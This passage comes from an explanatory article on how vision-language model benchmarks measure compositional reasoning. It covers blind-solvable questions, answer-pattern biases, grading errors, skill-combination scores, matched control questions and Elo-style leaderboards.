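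Another experiment changed the model's attention, which sets how much weight each part of the input gets in each layer of the network. Spreading that weight more evenly in the first four layers improved accuracy, while doing so in later layers made little difference. This is better evidence than a low score that the model has a problem combining inputs, because the researchers changed the suspected mechanism and accuracy improved.

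### The case for load

Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* that difficulty combining facts explains only part of compositional failure. Their framework, COMPASS, tests retrieval models, which score how well a caption fits an image but don't write answers. Search engines use such models to match pictures with text.

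In one example, a photo's caption mentions a ceiling and a dark brown sofa in the living room. The caption has five elements: three objects (sofa, living room, ceiling), one attribute (dark brown) and one relation (in). The researchers write five wrong captions, each with one element changed, such as "chair" for "sofa". The model passes the composed test if it scores the true caption above all five.

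For the decomposed test, they turn each element into a short caption of its own and pair it with the matching error. "There is a sofa in the image" competes with "There is a chair in the image", and so on. The model passes only if it wins all five contests. With each test scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the integration gap for a caption is

gap = decomposed score − composed score.

A positive average gap means that the model recognises the elements more reliably separately than together. Across seven models and three kinds of caption, 17 of the 21 average gaps were positive. Twelve of these were below 6 percentage points, but OpenCLIP's gap reached 17.56 on captions with objects and relations. CE-CLIP, which was trained on captions with deliberate errors, had negative gaps on all three kinds, from −4.96 to −20.27. NegCLIP, which was also trained on such captions, had a negative gap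 on one kind.

However, the formula is biased towards the composed test. A model that assigned scores at random would rank the true caption first out of six one time in six, or 16.7%, but would win five separate two-way contests only one time in 32, or 3.1%. Its gap would be −13.5 points, even though it can neither recognise nor combine anything. Real models don't score at random, but the same bias applies whenever they are unsure. The small positive gaps may therefore understate how much accuracy models lose when they have to combine elements, and CE-CLIP's negative gaps are weak evidence that it combines them well.

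The finding about load does not depend on this comparison. Gandhi and colleagues generated four wrong captions at a time that changed only objects, only attributes or only relations. They then estimated how accuracy on each kind depends on the number of elements in the caption:

accuracy = a + b₁ × objects + b₂ × attributes + b₃ × relations.

Accuracy on each skill fell mainly when captions contained more items of the same kind. Adding one attribute lowered attribute accuracy by 2.4 to 4.1 points, depending on the model and the type of caption. Adding objects usually raised attribute accuracy, perhaps because they give the model more context. But in captions with objects, attributes and relations, extra relations lowered attribute accuracy for six of the seven models, though the effect was statistically significant only for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B. CE-CLIP and NegCLIP also got worse as the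 number of similar elements rose, so the training that changed their integration gaps did not remove this effect.

In the card puzzles, going from four cards to eight doubles the number of costs, colours and compatibility lists, so load could account for a good part of that decline. Load can't account for the decline in the logic puzzles in *Compose and Fuse*, where the number of facts stayed at three and accuracy still fell by up to 49 points relative to text, or more for Baichuan. Retrieval models don't add, search or apply rules, so a small gap in COMPASS doesn't imply a small gap in a model that has to do those things before it answers. Both causes contribute, in proportions that depend on the task.

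### Whether reasoning step by step closes the gap

Step-by-step reasoning shrinks the gap, and on the card puzzles it may remove most of it. Dai and colleagues gave a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, 195 of the eight-card puzzles. It solved 11 when answering directly and 94, or 48.21%, when it reasoned through every card and condition before answering. Reasoning corrected 89 wrong answers but made 6 correct answers wrong.

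The researchers conclude from the 101 puzzles the model failed that a sizeable gap remains. But their software could read a selection in only 104 of the 195 responses, so about 91 of the failures had no usable answer and only about ten were wrong selections. Of the readable selections, 90% were valid. That figure is probably too high for all 195 puzzles, because the unfinished ones may have been harder, but the overall score of 48% is a poor estimate of how well the model reasons. The "Thinking" version of the same model hit its length limit on every puzzle, so its near-zero scores don't measure its ability to combine facts.

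Scoring problems like this affect text-only tests too. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) classifies 33% to 48% of maths problem families, depending on the model, as showing composition gaps. A review traced 22% to 29% of these cases to grading or format errors. Removing them still left 24% to 37% of families with composition gaps, so these gaps also occur without images.

Step-by-step reasoning also doesn't help on every task. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) tests models that take audio and text. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped all four models on factual questions but made two of them less accurate at maths.

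Tests from 2026 on larger models are less exact because they don't first check that a model can read every fact it has to combine. In *ComplexityWorld* (2026), models solve decision problems with several constraints. Replacing the image with a structured record of the same problem raised one OpenAI GPT model's score by 21.4 points and a Qwen model's by 40.6. Even a strong model evidently still does worse when it has to extract the problem from an image. The gains could come from better reading as well as easier combination.

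*The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026) compares reasoning on images with reasoning on text more directly, using questions that present the same knot structures either as diagrams or in a standard notation. With extended thinking, GPT-5's overall score rose from 43% to 52.25%. Nearly all the improvement was on questions in notation, including a 47-point gain on one task. Most changes on image-only tasks were small, and some scores fell. Claude, however, did better with images when judging whether two knots had the same structure. It was right about 90% of the time with diagrams but at chance with notation, with or without extended thinking.

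Reasoning seems to help most once the relevant facts are in words, which would explain why it helped so much with the cards, with their printed text and numbers. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) found a modest difference of the same kind in nine pairs of models answering questions about video. Thinking raised scores by 3.9 points on average on questions that required connecting several frames, and lowered them by 1.0 point on questions that only required perceiving the current view.

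Some combined tasks were still difficult for leading models in spring 2026, even with extended reasoning. *MMCL-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can learn from visual teaching material, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system, and apply it to new images. GPT-5.4 solved 26.5% of the 102 tasks with thinking and 14.7% without it. Scores on the individual requirements within each task were much higher, because many failed answers missed only one coordinate, table row or step.

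## High scores without using the image

A question can't test whether a model combines an image with text if the text alone gives the answer away. A blind-solvable question is one that a model answers correctly without seeing the image. Joshi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, give three examples from widely used benchmarks:

| Source of the answer | Question | Answer |
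|---|---|---|
| The wording | Mary writes the numbers 1 to 30. How often does she write the digit 2? | 13 |
| World knowledge | How many stages are in the development of a mosquito? | 4 |
| A frequent answer | What color is the toilet? | White |

Multiple-choice options can also give the answer away. If the question is what the man in the photo is riding, and the options are a horse, a lamp, a pond and a sandwich, a model can pick the horse without seeing the photo. Even when all four options are plausible, a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time.

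### How much accuracy survives

The simplest check is to run a benchmark again with the images removed. *MMGist* reports this check for 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. Five models from different companies answered each question eight times from the text alone. Their average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, which tests whether models can read school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the college-level test.

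*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that stronger models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1) kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when the images were removed. Three of the six benchmarks were medical, and the models kept the most accuracy on those, so the average might be lower for a different selection of benchmarks.

Ratios like these also include lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both scores:

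corrected share = (blind − chance) / (with image − chance).

Suppose a model scores 70% with the image and 40% without it on four-option questions, where chance is 25%. Without the image, it keeps 57% of its raw accuracy (40 / 70) but only a third of its accuracy above chance ((40 − 25) / (70 − 25)).

Refusals have the opposite effect and lower blind scores. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions chosen because they need the image. One of the models, GPT-5 nano, gave no readable choice in 67.5% of its responses without images, compared with 10.3% with images. A low blind score may therefore mean only that a model declined to guess.

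Joshi and colleagues counted the questions that models could answer without the image, instead of averaging scores. They gave 27 models, with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters each, only the text of 471,120 questions and discarded 54% of the questions as answerable without the image. They discarded 72% of general questions about images and 48% of questions about charts.

Those shares depend on a strict rule. For many open-ended questions, one correct answer from any of the 27 models was enough to discard the question. If each model had only a 2% chance of answering correctly, and their guesses were independent, at least one of the 27 would be correct 42% of the time. The shares therefore show how much a cautious filter removes, which is a lot more than any one model could answer without the image. The gain from adding the image is easier to interpret. It averaged 60.2 points on counting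 questions but only 13.0 on maths questions.

### Training a text-only model on the test

A blind test measures what a model can already answer from text alone, but not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark's answers. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should look for these patterns before releasing a benchmark.

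Their main example is VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions about videos of indoor scenes, such as how many chairs a room contains or how large an object is. Templates generated most of the questions, and more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". CV-Bench, a benchmark for still images, has similar patterns. Some of its questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and bookcases are the closer object in none of the 42 questions that mention them.

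To measure how much a model could gain from such patterns, the researchers split a benchmark's questions at random into five parts. They train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the text and correct answers of four parts, then test it on the text of the fifth. They repeat this with each part as the test, so the model never trains on the questions it is tested on. They then subtract the score the model got before this training, to separate what it learned from what it already knew.

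| Benchmark, text only | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The gains come from unrounded scores. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability that the model gives to the correct option.)

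On MMMU, Qwen learned almost nothing from the other questions. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, even though the researchers counted its refusals as wrong. It probably relied on knowledge it already had. Scores on MMMU without the image also rise with language model size, which fits this explanation.

The stress test can also distinguish between benchmarks that look equally sound in a blind test. Before training, Qwen scored close to chance on both MMStar (24.2) and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5). Training raised its score by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 points on MMStar.

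A model can learn the patterns in a benchmark's answers without training on the test answers themselves, because a developer can generate training questions from the same templates, and those will have much the same patterns. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that takes video, on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Anyone who saw only the first number would think that the model had become much better at judging space.

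The researchers then made a shorter version, VSI-Bench-Debiased. Using hand-written rules for each type of question, they removed the 54% of questions whose answers were easiest to predict. One rule, for example, targets objects whose size is close to the average for their type. The trained LLaVA-Video-7B did as follows:

| Version | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
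| Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing 54% of the questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average, so the wider gap comes from which questions the rules removed. Debiasing only partly fixes the problem, since the model still gets about two thirds of its debiased score without the video. The rules also removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so the original and debiased versions test different mixes of skills.

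### How the answer format changes the score

Joshi and colleagues removed the answer options from AI2D and had the models write their own answers. Average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%. The models had earned some of those 37 points by guessing or ruling out unlikely options. But producing an answer is also harder than recognising one, and a judge model graded the written answers, so the drop does not measure only guessing and elimination.

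When a question makes no sense without its options, the researchers ask it several times with the options rotated, and give the model credit only if it answers correctly every time. With four options and four rotations, random guessing succeeds 0.4% of the time instead of 25%. This removes most lucky guesses, but a model trained on facts about mosquitoes can still pass the mosquito question without using the diagram.

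On open-ended questions, models can instead lose points for correct answers, as with the model that lost a point for "dog" when the stored answer was "dogs". *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. In one case, a model got no credit for "Air France" because the stored answer was "Airfrance".

Researchers collected about 37,000 answers from six models that had been scored as wrong on six benchmarks, and used a judge model to check whether each meant the same as the stored answer. In a sample that people also checked, 97.6% of the answers the judge accepted were acceptable. The judge didn't see the images, but this matters less for comparing two short texts than for grading a full answer.

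| Benchmark | Share of errors that were acceptable | Average correction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA (text in photos) | 28–48% | +9.2 |
| TextVQA | 21–32% | +4.9 |
| ChartQA, machine-written questions | 0–4% | +0.2 |

These figures are for the four open models. The corrections were largest where models read out names and signs, which people can write in several ways, and smallest where most answers were numbers. They rarely changed the models' order, but they were often larger than the gaps between models ranked next to each other. On TextVQA, Llama 3.2 led InternVL3 by 1.3 points in the official scores but was 0.1 points behind after the correction.

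The researchers checked only answers already marked wrong, so their corrections can only raise a score. A benchmark score can be too high because some questions can be answered without the image, and too low because strict matching rejects some correct answers. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

Small changes to the instructions can also affect scores. Ye and colleagues tried seven harmless rewordings, such as asking for the answer in one word or number. On questions about infographics, an average of 29.4% of Gemma 3's individual results flipped between right and wrong, and its score fell by 14.8 points. Some of that fall reflects real changes in the answers, since a model may respond differently to a different prompt.

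A simple program that strips extra words and accepts more versions of each stored answer recovered only 17% of the wrongly rejected answers. Recovering most of the rest required recognizing paraphrases or alternative names.

### Leaks, easy questions and wrong answer keys

Models can train on a static benchmark's questions because the benchmark reuses them. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) explains why outsiders can rarely tell whether this has happened. Developers often keep their training data secret, checking all of it for test questions is extremely expensive, and many recent models come with no report of any attempt to remove them. This is good evidence that leaks could inflate scores, but it doesn't show by how much.

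A blind test may also miss a leak. A model that has memorised a picture together with its question and answer may need the picture to recall the answer. It would then fail without the picture and appear to be using it properly. The paper proposes detecting leaks by altering the content of test items, since a model that only remembers an answer is likely to do worse once the item changes.

Many questions have also become too easy to distinguish between current models. In the *MMGist* audit, 12 models of varying strength averaged above 90% on 49.7% of the questions.

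Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve, because they account for more of the remaining errors. After MMGist removed easy questions and those that models could answer without the image, 8,831 were left. Human reviewers confirmed faults, including wrong stored answers, ambiguous questions and scoring problems, in 1,569 of these (18%).

Joshi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to check every question that all their models had got wrong. It rejected 1.4% of ChartQA but 17.2% of its harder successor, ChartQAPro, and 24.3% of MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. They told it to reject a question when in doubt, so it probably rejected some valid ones. Still, part of the difficulty of these newer tests seems to come from faulty questions.

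Running all these questions takes a lot of computing time. Running Qwen3-VL-8B on the full collection of about 578,000 questions took 39 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and the version that reasons at length took 167 hours. One evaluation of a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the 18 benchmarks in the MMGist audit took 775 GPU hours.

Both teams therefore released smaller sets. MMGist has 7,262 questions, 31% of the original pool, and ranks 27 models in nearly the same order as the full pool (a rank correlation of 0.98). Joshi and colleagues warn that even a random selection of questions can preserve the order if the models differ widely in size, while being of little use for comparing models of similar strength.

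Joshi and colleagues built their own set, DatBench, mainly from questions that strong models tend to get right and weak ones tend to get wrong. It runs 13 times faster on average. But this selection rule is a problem for measuring joint ability, because it would drop any question that requires a combination of skills no current model has. Every model fails such a question, so it can't separate them. Joshi and colleagues reserve up to 20% of the set for questions that every model failed but that GPT-5.2 judged valid.

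### What filtering can prove

Benchmark designers can find and remove questions that models can answer without the image. MMGist removed questions that its text-only models answered correctly more than half the time, or more than 80% of the time for yes/no questions. After all its filters, only 15.7% of MMMU remained, compared with 96% of ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles.

MMStar shows that such filtering can work well. Degtiarev and colleagues found that their three models, taken together, were no more accurate with the image than without it on 303 of its 1,500 questions, or 20.2%. Most of this is coincidence, because 17.0% of the questions still met this condition when the researchers shuffled the blind results among them. That leaves an excess of 3.2 percentage points, or about 48 questions, mostly in maths and science. All three models were right without the image on only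 26 of the 303 questions, and on 164 every model was wrong both with and without the image.

Models also score very low on some newer questions when they aren't given the image. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Six open models answered roughly 1% to 9% of these questions correctly without the image.

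The new wording can't fully explain the low scores without the image, because the same models scored only 5% to 9% on the original questions without the image, compared with 40% to 69% with it. The choice of models and the answer format may also matter. Writing the questions automatically still left a lot of work for people. Reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers in the hardest set, which Gemini wrote from the image alone.

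Filtering has to continue as models improve, since a stronger language model may know answers that today's models don't. But passing even a perfect filter would show only that a model needs something from the image to answer the question. Answering "What does the sign say?" requires the image and little more than the ability to read. In the milk example, a model could answer correctly by picking the smaller carton, without reading any prices. It would do worse without the photo, so the question would pass the filter.

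*Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter et al., 2026) shows how little of an image a model may need for POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in a picture. Without the image, the models' accuracy fell to near chance, so POPE passes the blind test. But when the researchers randomly deleted three quarters of the pieces a model divides the image into, accuracy fell by only about 3% for two of the models.

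They also replaced the object each question asked about with an unrelated one, so that the right answer became "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered "yes" 63% of the time, and Qwen3-VL-4B 27% of the time. The models probably inferred the missing object from the rest of the scene, such as a glove from a baseball field, so they were using the image, but not always the part the question was about.

A tester has to remove one kind of evidence at a time to find out whether a question requires several skills. With the milk cartons, the tester could blur only the price labels, then restore them and hide which carton each belongs to. If a model's accuracy stays the same after either change, its original answers don't show that it used both kinds of evidence.

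## Benchmarks that require several skills at once

Test designers can also write questions that require more than one skill. Yu and colleagues did this systematically with MM-Vet, first released in 2023. The models they tested are long out of date, but the design is worth examining in detail because newer tests share its main weakness.

MM-Vet has 218 questions on 200 images. The researchers labelled each question with the skills it requires, choosing from the six in the milk carton example. The labels form 16 combinations. Two of these contain only one skill (recognition or text reading), and the other 14 contain two to four.

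### One question, from photo to grade

One photo shows fuel prices, and the question is "How many gallons of supreme gasoline can I get with $50?" The question is labelled as text reading and maths. The model has to find the price of supreme, $3.659 a gallon, and divide 50 by it, which gives 13.66. Either 13.6 or 13.7 matches the reference answer. GPT-4V answered approximately 13.7 gallons.

GPT-4 then grades the answer. It receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not the photo. It also receives seven graded examples that show how to give partial credit. In one, an equation has the solutions −1 and −5, and an answer that gives only −1 earns 0.5. GPT-4 returns a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and GPT-4V's answer about the fuel earned 1.0. Because GPT-4 sometimes scores the same answer differently, the researchers ran the grading five times and averaged the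 results.

The overall score is the average over all N questions:

S = (Σ sᵢ / N) × 100%,

where sᵢ is the score on question i. The score for a skill or a combination is the same average over only the questions that carry that label:

S_C = (Σ sᵢ for i in C / N_C) × 100%,

where C is the set of those questions and N_C is their number. The fuel question therefore counts towards four results: the overall score, text reading, maths, and the combination of the two.

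Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4's grading with a person's on 138 questions with clear-cut answers. GPT-4's scores differed from the person's by 0.042 on average, compared with 0.273 for a keyword-matching program. That is good agreement, but they checked only one system's answers and left out the questions that are hardest to grade, such as requests to explain a meme.

### Why a wrong answer is hard to trace

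Another MM-Vet question asks which car is on parking spot 33. The spot is empty, but GPT-4V answered that the blue car was there and scored 0, which lowered its results for recognition, text reading and spatial awareness. Those results would be the same whether it misread the number, matched the number to the wrong space, or accepted the question's suggestion that a car was parked there.

The maths score is especially hard to interpret because every maths question in MM-Vet also requires reading text. One of the systems tested, MM-ReAct, let GPT-4 call separate programs for reading text and for calculating. It scored 69.2% on maths, against 58.6% for GPT-4V. Yu and colleagues suggest that the calculating program explains this, but the text-reading program could explain it just as well. The language model mattered too, since the same system scored only 26.2% with GPT-3.5.

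Comparing a model's scores on different combinations of skills can't reliably show why it fails, because each combination has different questions and some sets are harder than others. If a model does well on text reading alone and badly on text reading with maths, it may be weak at maths, or the second set of questions may be harder.

The enlarged version of the benchmark shows how misleading this comparison can be. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MM-Vet v2*, kept the original 218 questions and added 299 new ones. They also added a seventh skill, understanding a sequence of images and text, for tasks such as finding three differences between two pictures. Here are three models' scores on four of the combinations in the new version:

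| Skills required | GPT-4V (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reading | 85.5 | 89.9 | 83.8 |
| Text reading, spatial awareness | 80.4 | 82.5 | 86.5 |
| Text reading, maths | 63.6 | 63.6 | 54.5 |
| Text reading, spatial awareness, maths | 86.0 | 99.3 | 86.7 |

All three models do much better on questions that require text reading, spatial awareness and maths than on questions that require only text reading and maths. Needing an extra skill can't make a question easier, so the two-skill questions are probably harder in some other way, for instance because the text is small or the sums are awkward.

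Some of these sets are also tiny. The scores for text reading with maths are mostly multiples of 1/11 (54.5% is 6/11 and 63.6% is 7/11), so the set probably has 11 questions, and the enlarged version seems to have added none. GPT-4o leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this set by one question.

The usual formula for sampling error shows how little so few questions can tell us. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, and we treat the questions as a random sample from all those the designers could have written, the standard error is

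√(p(1 − p) / n).

With 10 questions and a score of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or 15.5 percentage points. The 95% range extends about twice that far on either side, from roughly 30% to 90%, though partial credit makes it somewhat narrower. To narrow the range to 5 points on either side, the designers would need about 370 questions for that one combination, which is more than the original MM-Vet has in total.

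The overall scores are steadier, but less steady than their margins of error suggest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the enlarged version in 2024 with 71.8%, ahead of GPT-4o at 71.0%, each with a stated margin of 0.2 points. That margin covers only inconsistency in GPT-4's grading. The choice of 517 questions adds an uncertainty of up to about 4 points in either direction, so the test doesn't establish which model was better.

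Mixed questions catch mistakes that separate tests would miss. One new question shows two iron balls of different weights hanging from the Leaning Tower of Pisa and asks which would land first if someone cut both ropes at once. GPT-4V answered that they would land together, which is the textbook answer for balls dropped from the same height. The reference answer is ball A, presumably because the picture shows it hanging lower. GPT-4V could get full marks on separate tests of physics and judging positions and still fail this question.

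Both versions are static benchmarks, so their questions could also leak into training data. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj group MM-Vet with a generation of tests whose users look for leaked questions only after the fact. For 50 of MM-Vet's questions, even the reference answers came from the internet.

### Inferring what the picture leaves out

Current models still struggle with some questions that require several skills at once. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as what happened a moment earlier, whether a car would fit into a gap, or why someone stopped running after a bus. To answer, a model has to pick out the relevant evidence and combine it with everyday knowledge about objects and people.

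In one task, the image shows a small robot lying upside down with its wheels in the air. The question is what would have to happen for it to move by itself. The reference answer is that someone must turn it over. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered that it needed power and a program to turn its wheels, which is reasonable for robots in general but doesn't account for this one being upside down.

Reviewers rejected questions that could be answered from just a close-up of the relevant part of the image, questions that require expert knowledge, and questions whose answers they didn't all agree on. They kept 522 of the 3,466 questions, 288 about images and 234 about videos.

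The grading is stricter than MM-Vet's. The writer of each question breaks the reference answer into one or more facts that a correct answer must state. A judge model, Claude Opus 5, checks the tested model's answer for each fact without seeing the image, and the answer is marked correct only if it states all of them. Models from two other companies graded the same answers and agreed with Claude's verdicts more than 95% of the time.

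Each of 25 models tried every task three times. The best, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 53.6% at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6.1 Sol was next with 46.6%, then Claude Opus 5.5 with 44.6%. Twenty people scored 93.1% under the same conditions. The test excluded questions that people disagreed about, which explains some of the gap, but not all of it.

Few of the questions can be answered without the images and videos. When GPT-6 Astra was tested without them, it averaged 6.6% and answered only 4 of the 522 tasks correctly on all three attempts. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that even the strongest of these models often fail to reach conclusions that most adults easily draw from images.

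It gives weaker evidence about why models fail. Guo and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 label the main cause of 8,573 wrong answers. Claude attributed 53% to misreading something visible, 41% to missing or misreading something the scene only implies, and 5% to faulty reasoning from the right facts. But it worked from the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. In the robot example, GPT-6 Sol's answer never mentions the robot's position, so Claude couldn't tell whether the model had failed to detect that the robot was upside down, or had detected it but not treated it as relevant.

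An experiment with tools is more informative, because it changes what a model can do and measures the result. On about three quarters of the tasks, the researchers let four models examine the image or video repeatedly, for instance by cropping and zooming. Wrong answers fell from 944 to 759. Errors from missing the decisive clue fell by 29%, so the models could find some of those clues when they looked more carefully. Errors from mistaking an overlap in the flat picture for real alignment in depth hardly changed (102 before, 101 after). In one such question, the model must judge whether the "T" of a shop sign would hit a stop sign if it fell straight down, and enlarging the photo doesn't show how far apart the two signs are.

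### Three correct answers in a row

Scientists often have to read images that mix pictures, labels and scales. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 such tasks collected from biologists and chemists, including cell counts, maps of circular DNA and evolutionary trees. A model has to find the right feature, read it against a scale or a convention of the field, and often calculate something from it. The answers are short, and a judge model compares each one with a reference answer that several experts have checked.

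The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version in which models can write code and enlarge or measure the image. Its *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives each model three separate attempts at every task and counts a task as solved only if all three answers are right. For most of its other tests, the company averages over the attempts instead, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

The first task shows a gel, a slab on which proteins separate by weight, and asks for the approximate weight of the protein in spot 22. The correct range is 40 to 50 kilodaltons. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six steps. Grok 4.7 took 27 steps, looked at the image 20 times and answered 50 to 70 kilodaltons. Its markings on the image suggest that it measured the printed number "22" and the tip of its arrow instead of the faint spot. The likely mistake is far easier to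 find with this record of steps and markings than from the final answer alone, though someone still has to read the record.

On 6 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 of the 161 tasks, or 64%. GPT-6 Astra had 101, and with this many tasks a difference of two is well within the sampling error. The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro is more informative:

| Model | Right at least once | Right all three times |
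|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about 75% | 63% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 75% | 45% |

The two models can solve about the same number of tasks, but Kimi's answers change between attempts on about 30% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra's on about 12%. The models would look equal if a tester counted a task as solved after one success in three attempts, but a laboratory relying on the results would quickly notice the difference.

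Requiring three correct answers also removes most lucky guesses. When GPT-6 Astra tried *Humanity's Sixth Sense* without the images and videos, it got 67 tasks right at least once. Counting only the tasks it got right all three times would have cut its blind score from 6.6% to 0.8%. But the rule also lowers the scores of models that are usually right. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will get all three right only 51% of the time.

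Repeating a test can't show which skill failed. A model whose answers vary might be reading the scale correctly only some of the time, or reading it correctly every time and occasionally making mistakes in the calculation. Repetition also doesn't catch a shortcut that works every time, such as always picking the smaller carton of milk.

### Testing the parts of the same question

A tester who wants to find the fault needs single-skill controls that match the mixed question, like the Extract and Solve tests that Wang and colleagues used on charts. For the fuel question, one control would ask only for the price of supreme, and the other would state the price and leave out the photo. If a model gets the whole question wrong, its results on the controls narrow down the cause:

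| Reads the price | Divides, given the price | Most likely cause of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Reading |
| Yes | No | Calculation |
| No | No | Either or both |
| Yes | Yes | Combining the two, or an occasional slip |

The last row would count as a composition failure. MM-Vet can't identify one, because its questions that require only text reading use other photos.

Occasional errors are a plausible alternative explanation for a failure on the whole question. Suppose a model reads the price correctly 90% of the time, divides correctly 90% of the time, and happens to pass both controls. If its errors are independent, it will still fail the whole question 19% of the time, even if it has no special difficulty combining the steps. Testers can estimate this expected failure rate by running each version several times, which takes nine runs per question for three versions with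 three attempts each. Only a clearly higher failure rate would suggest a problem with combining the steps.

None of the tests above includes a full set of such controls, but partial versions exist. *A Benchmark for Multimodal Scientific Reasoning*, a summary of tests on chemistry and materials science, gives results for two tasks on X-ray diffraction patterns, which are charts with peaks that help identify a crystal. Models found the highest peak with an average accuracy of 0.74 but ranked the peaks by height with an accuracy of only 0.28. Giving them the peaks as text improved their results on identifying peaks by roughly 35%. This comparison is fairer than MM-Vet's because both tasks use the same kind of image. But ranking requires both reading several peaks and comparing them, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to either step alone.

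Lau and colleagues come closer by giving the same models the same 161 tasks with and without tools:

| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 49.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8 | 7.0 |

(These are averages over three attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the 64% that Gemini 4 Carbon scored under the stricter rule. Where a model ran with two sets of tools, the table gives the better result.)

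The researchers conclude that the models have much of the scientific knowledge they need but can't apply it to an image they look at only once. The large gains with tools support this, since cropping an image adds no knowledge of biology. But the tools also let a model calculate with code and check its work, and the runs with tools used 10 to 432 times as much text. Better reading of the images, better arithmetic and longer reasoning could all have contributed. Supplying the correct readings as text, without any tools, would separate the effect of better reading from the other two.

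A control question cannot test whether a model would notice on its own which detail matters, because the control gives that detail away. This limit matters most for questions like the one about the robot. The natural control there would be to ask whether the robot is upside down. A model that answers yes can see the robot's position when asked about it, but the original question also required it to notice, unprompted, that the position was what mattered.

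## How votes become a ranking, and what the ranking hides

Visitors to a voting site supply their own images and questions, usually without saying which detail matters. Their prompts could therefore test whether a model notices that detail on its own, which a control question can't do. But each comparison produces only a vote, and a leaderboard reduces all of a model's votes to one number.

### From single votes to a score

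Most leaderboards calculate that number with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each competitor one strength score and predicts the chance that one beats another from the difference. Lu and colleagues use it on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 100 points predicts a 64% win rate, and a lead of 400 points predicts odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. Only differences count, so adding 500 points to every model's score would change no prediction. The formula also works in reverse, from a win rate p to a lead in points:

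lead = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

The original Elo system updates both players' ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues fit all the votes at once, searching for the scores that make those votes most probable.

A fit that gives each model one score can't match the result of every pairing. On WildVision, GPT-4o had 1235 points and GPT-4V had 1132, which predicts that GPT-4o would win 64% of their contests. It won 77%.

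The formula has no place for ties, so Lu and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each model, which narrows the gap between scores when ties are frequent. If a model has six wins, two losses and two ties against a rival, its win rate is 70%, a lead of 147 points. Without the ties, its win rate would be 75%, a lead of 191 points.

### Who writes the prompts

WildVision and VisionArena are the two best-documented sets of votes on image chats. WildVision's users upload their own images, most often from games, films and television. They mostly ask models to recognise, describe or analyse something. By 29 May 2024, the site had ratings for 22 models.

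VisionArena contains data from Chatbot Arena from February to September 2024. It has 30,000 comparisons between 17 models, made by about 14,000 users, and 200,000 ordinary chats. About 62% of the comparisons are in English. Chou and colleagues think most users live in North America, Europe or East Asia and work in science or technology. They warn that the data contains too little on medicine, maps and help for people with poor eyesight.

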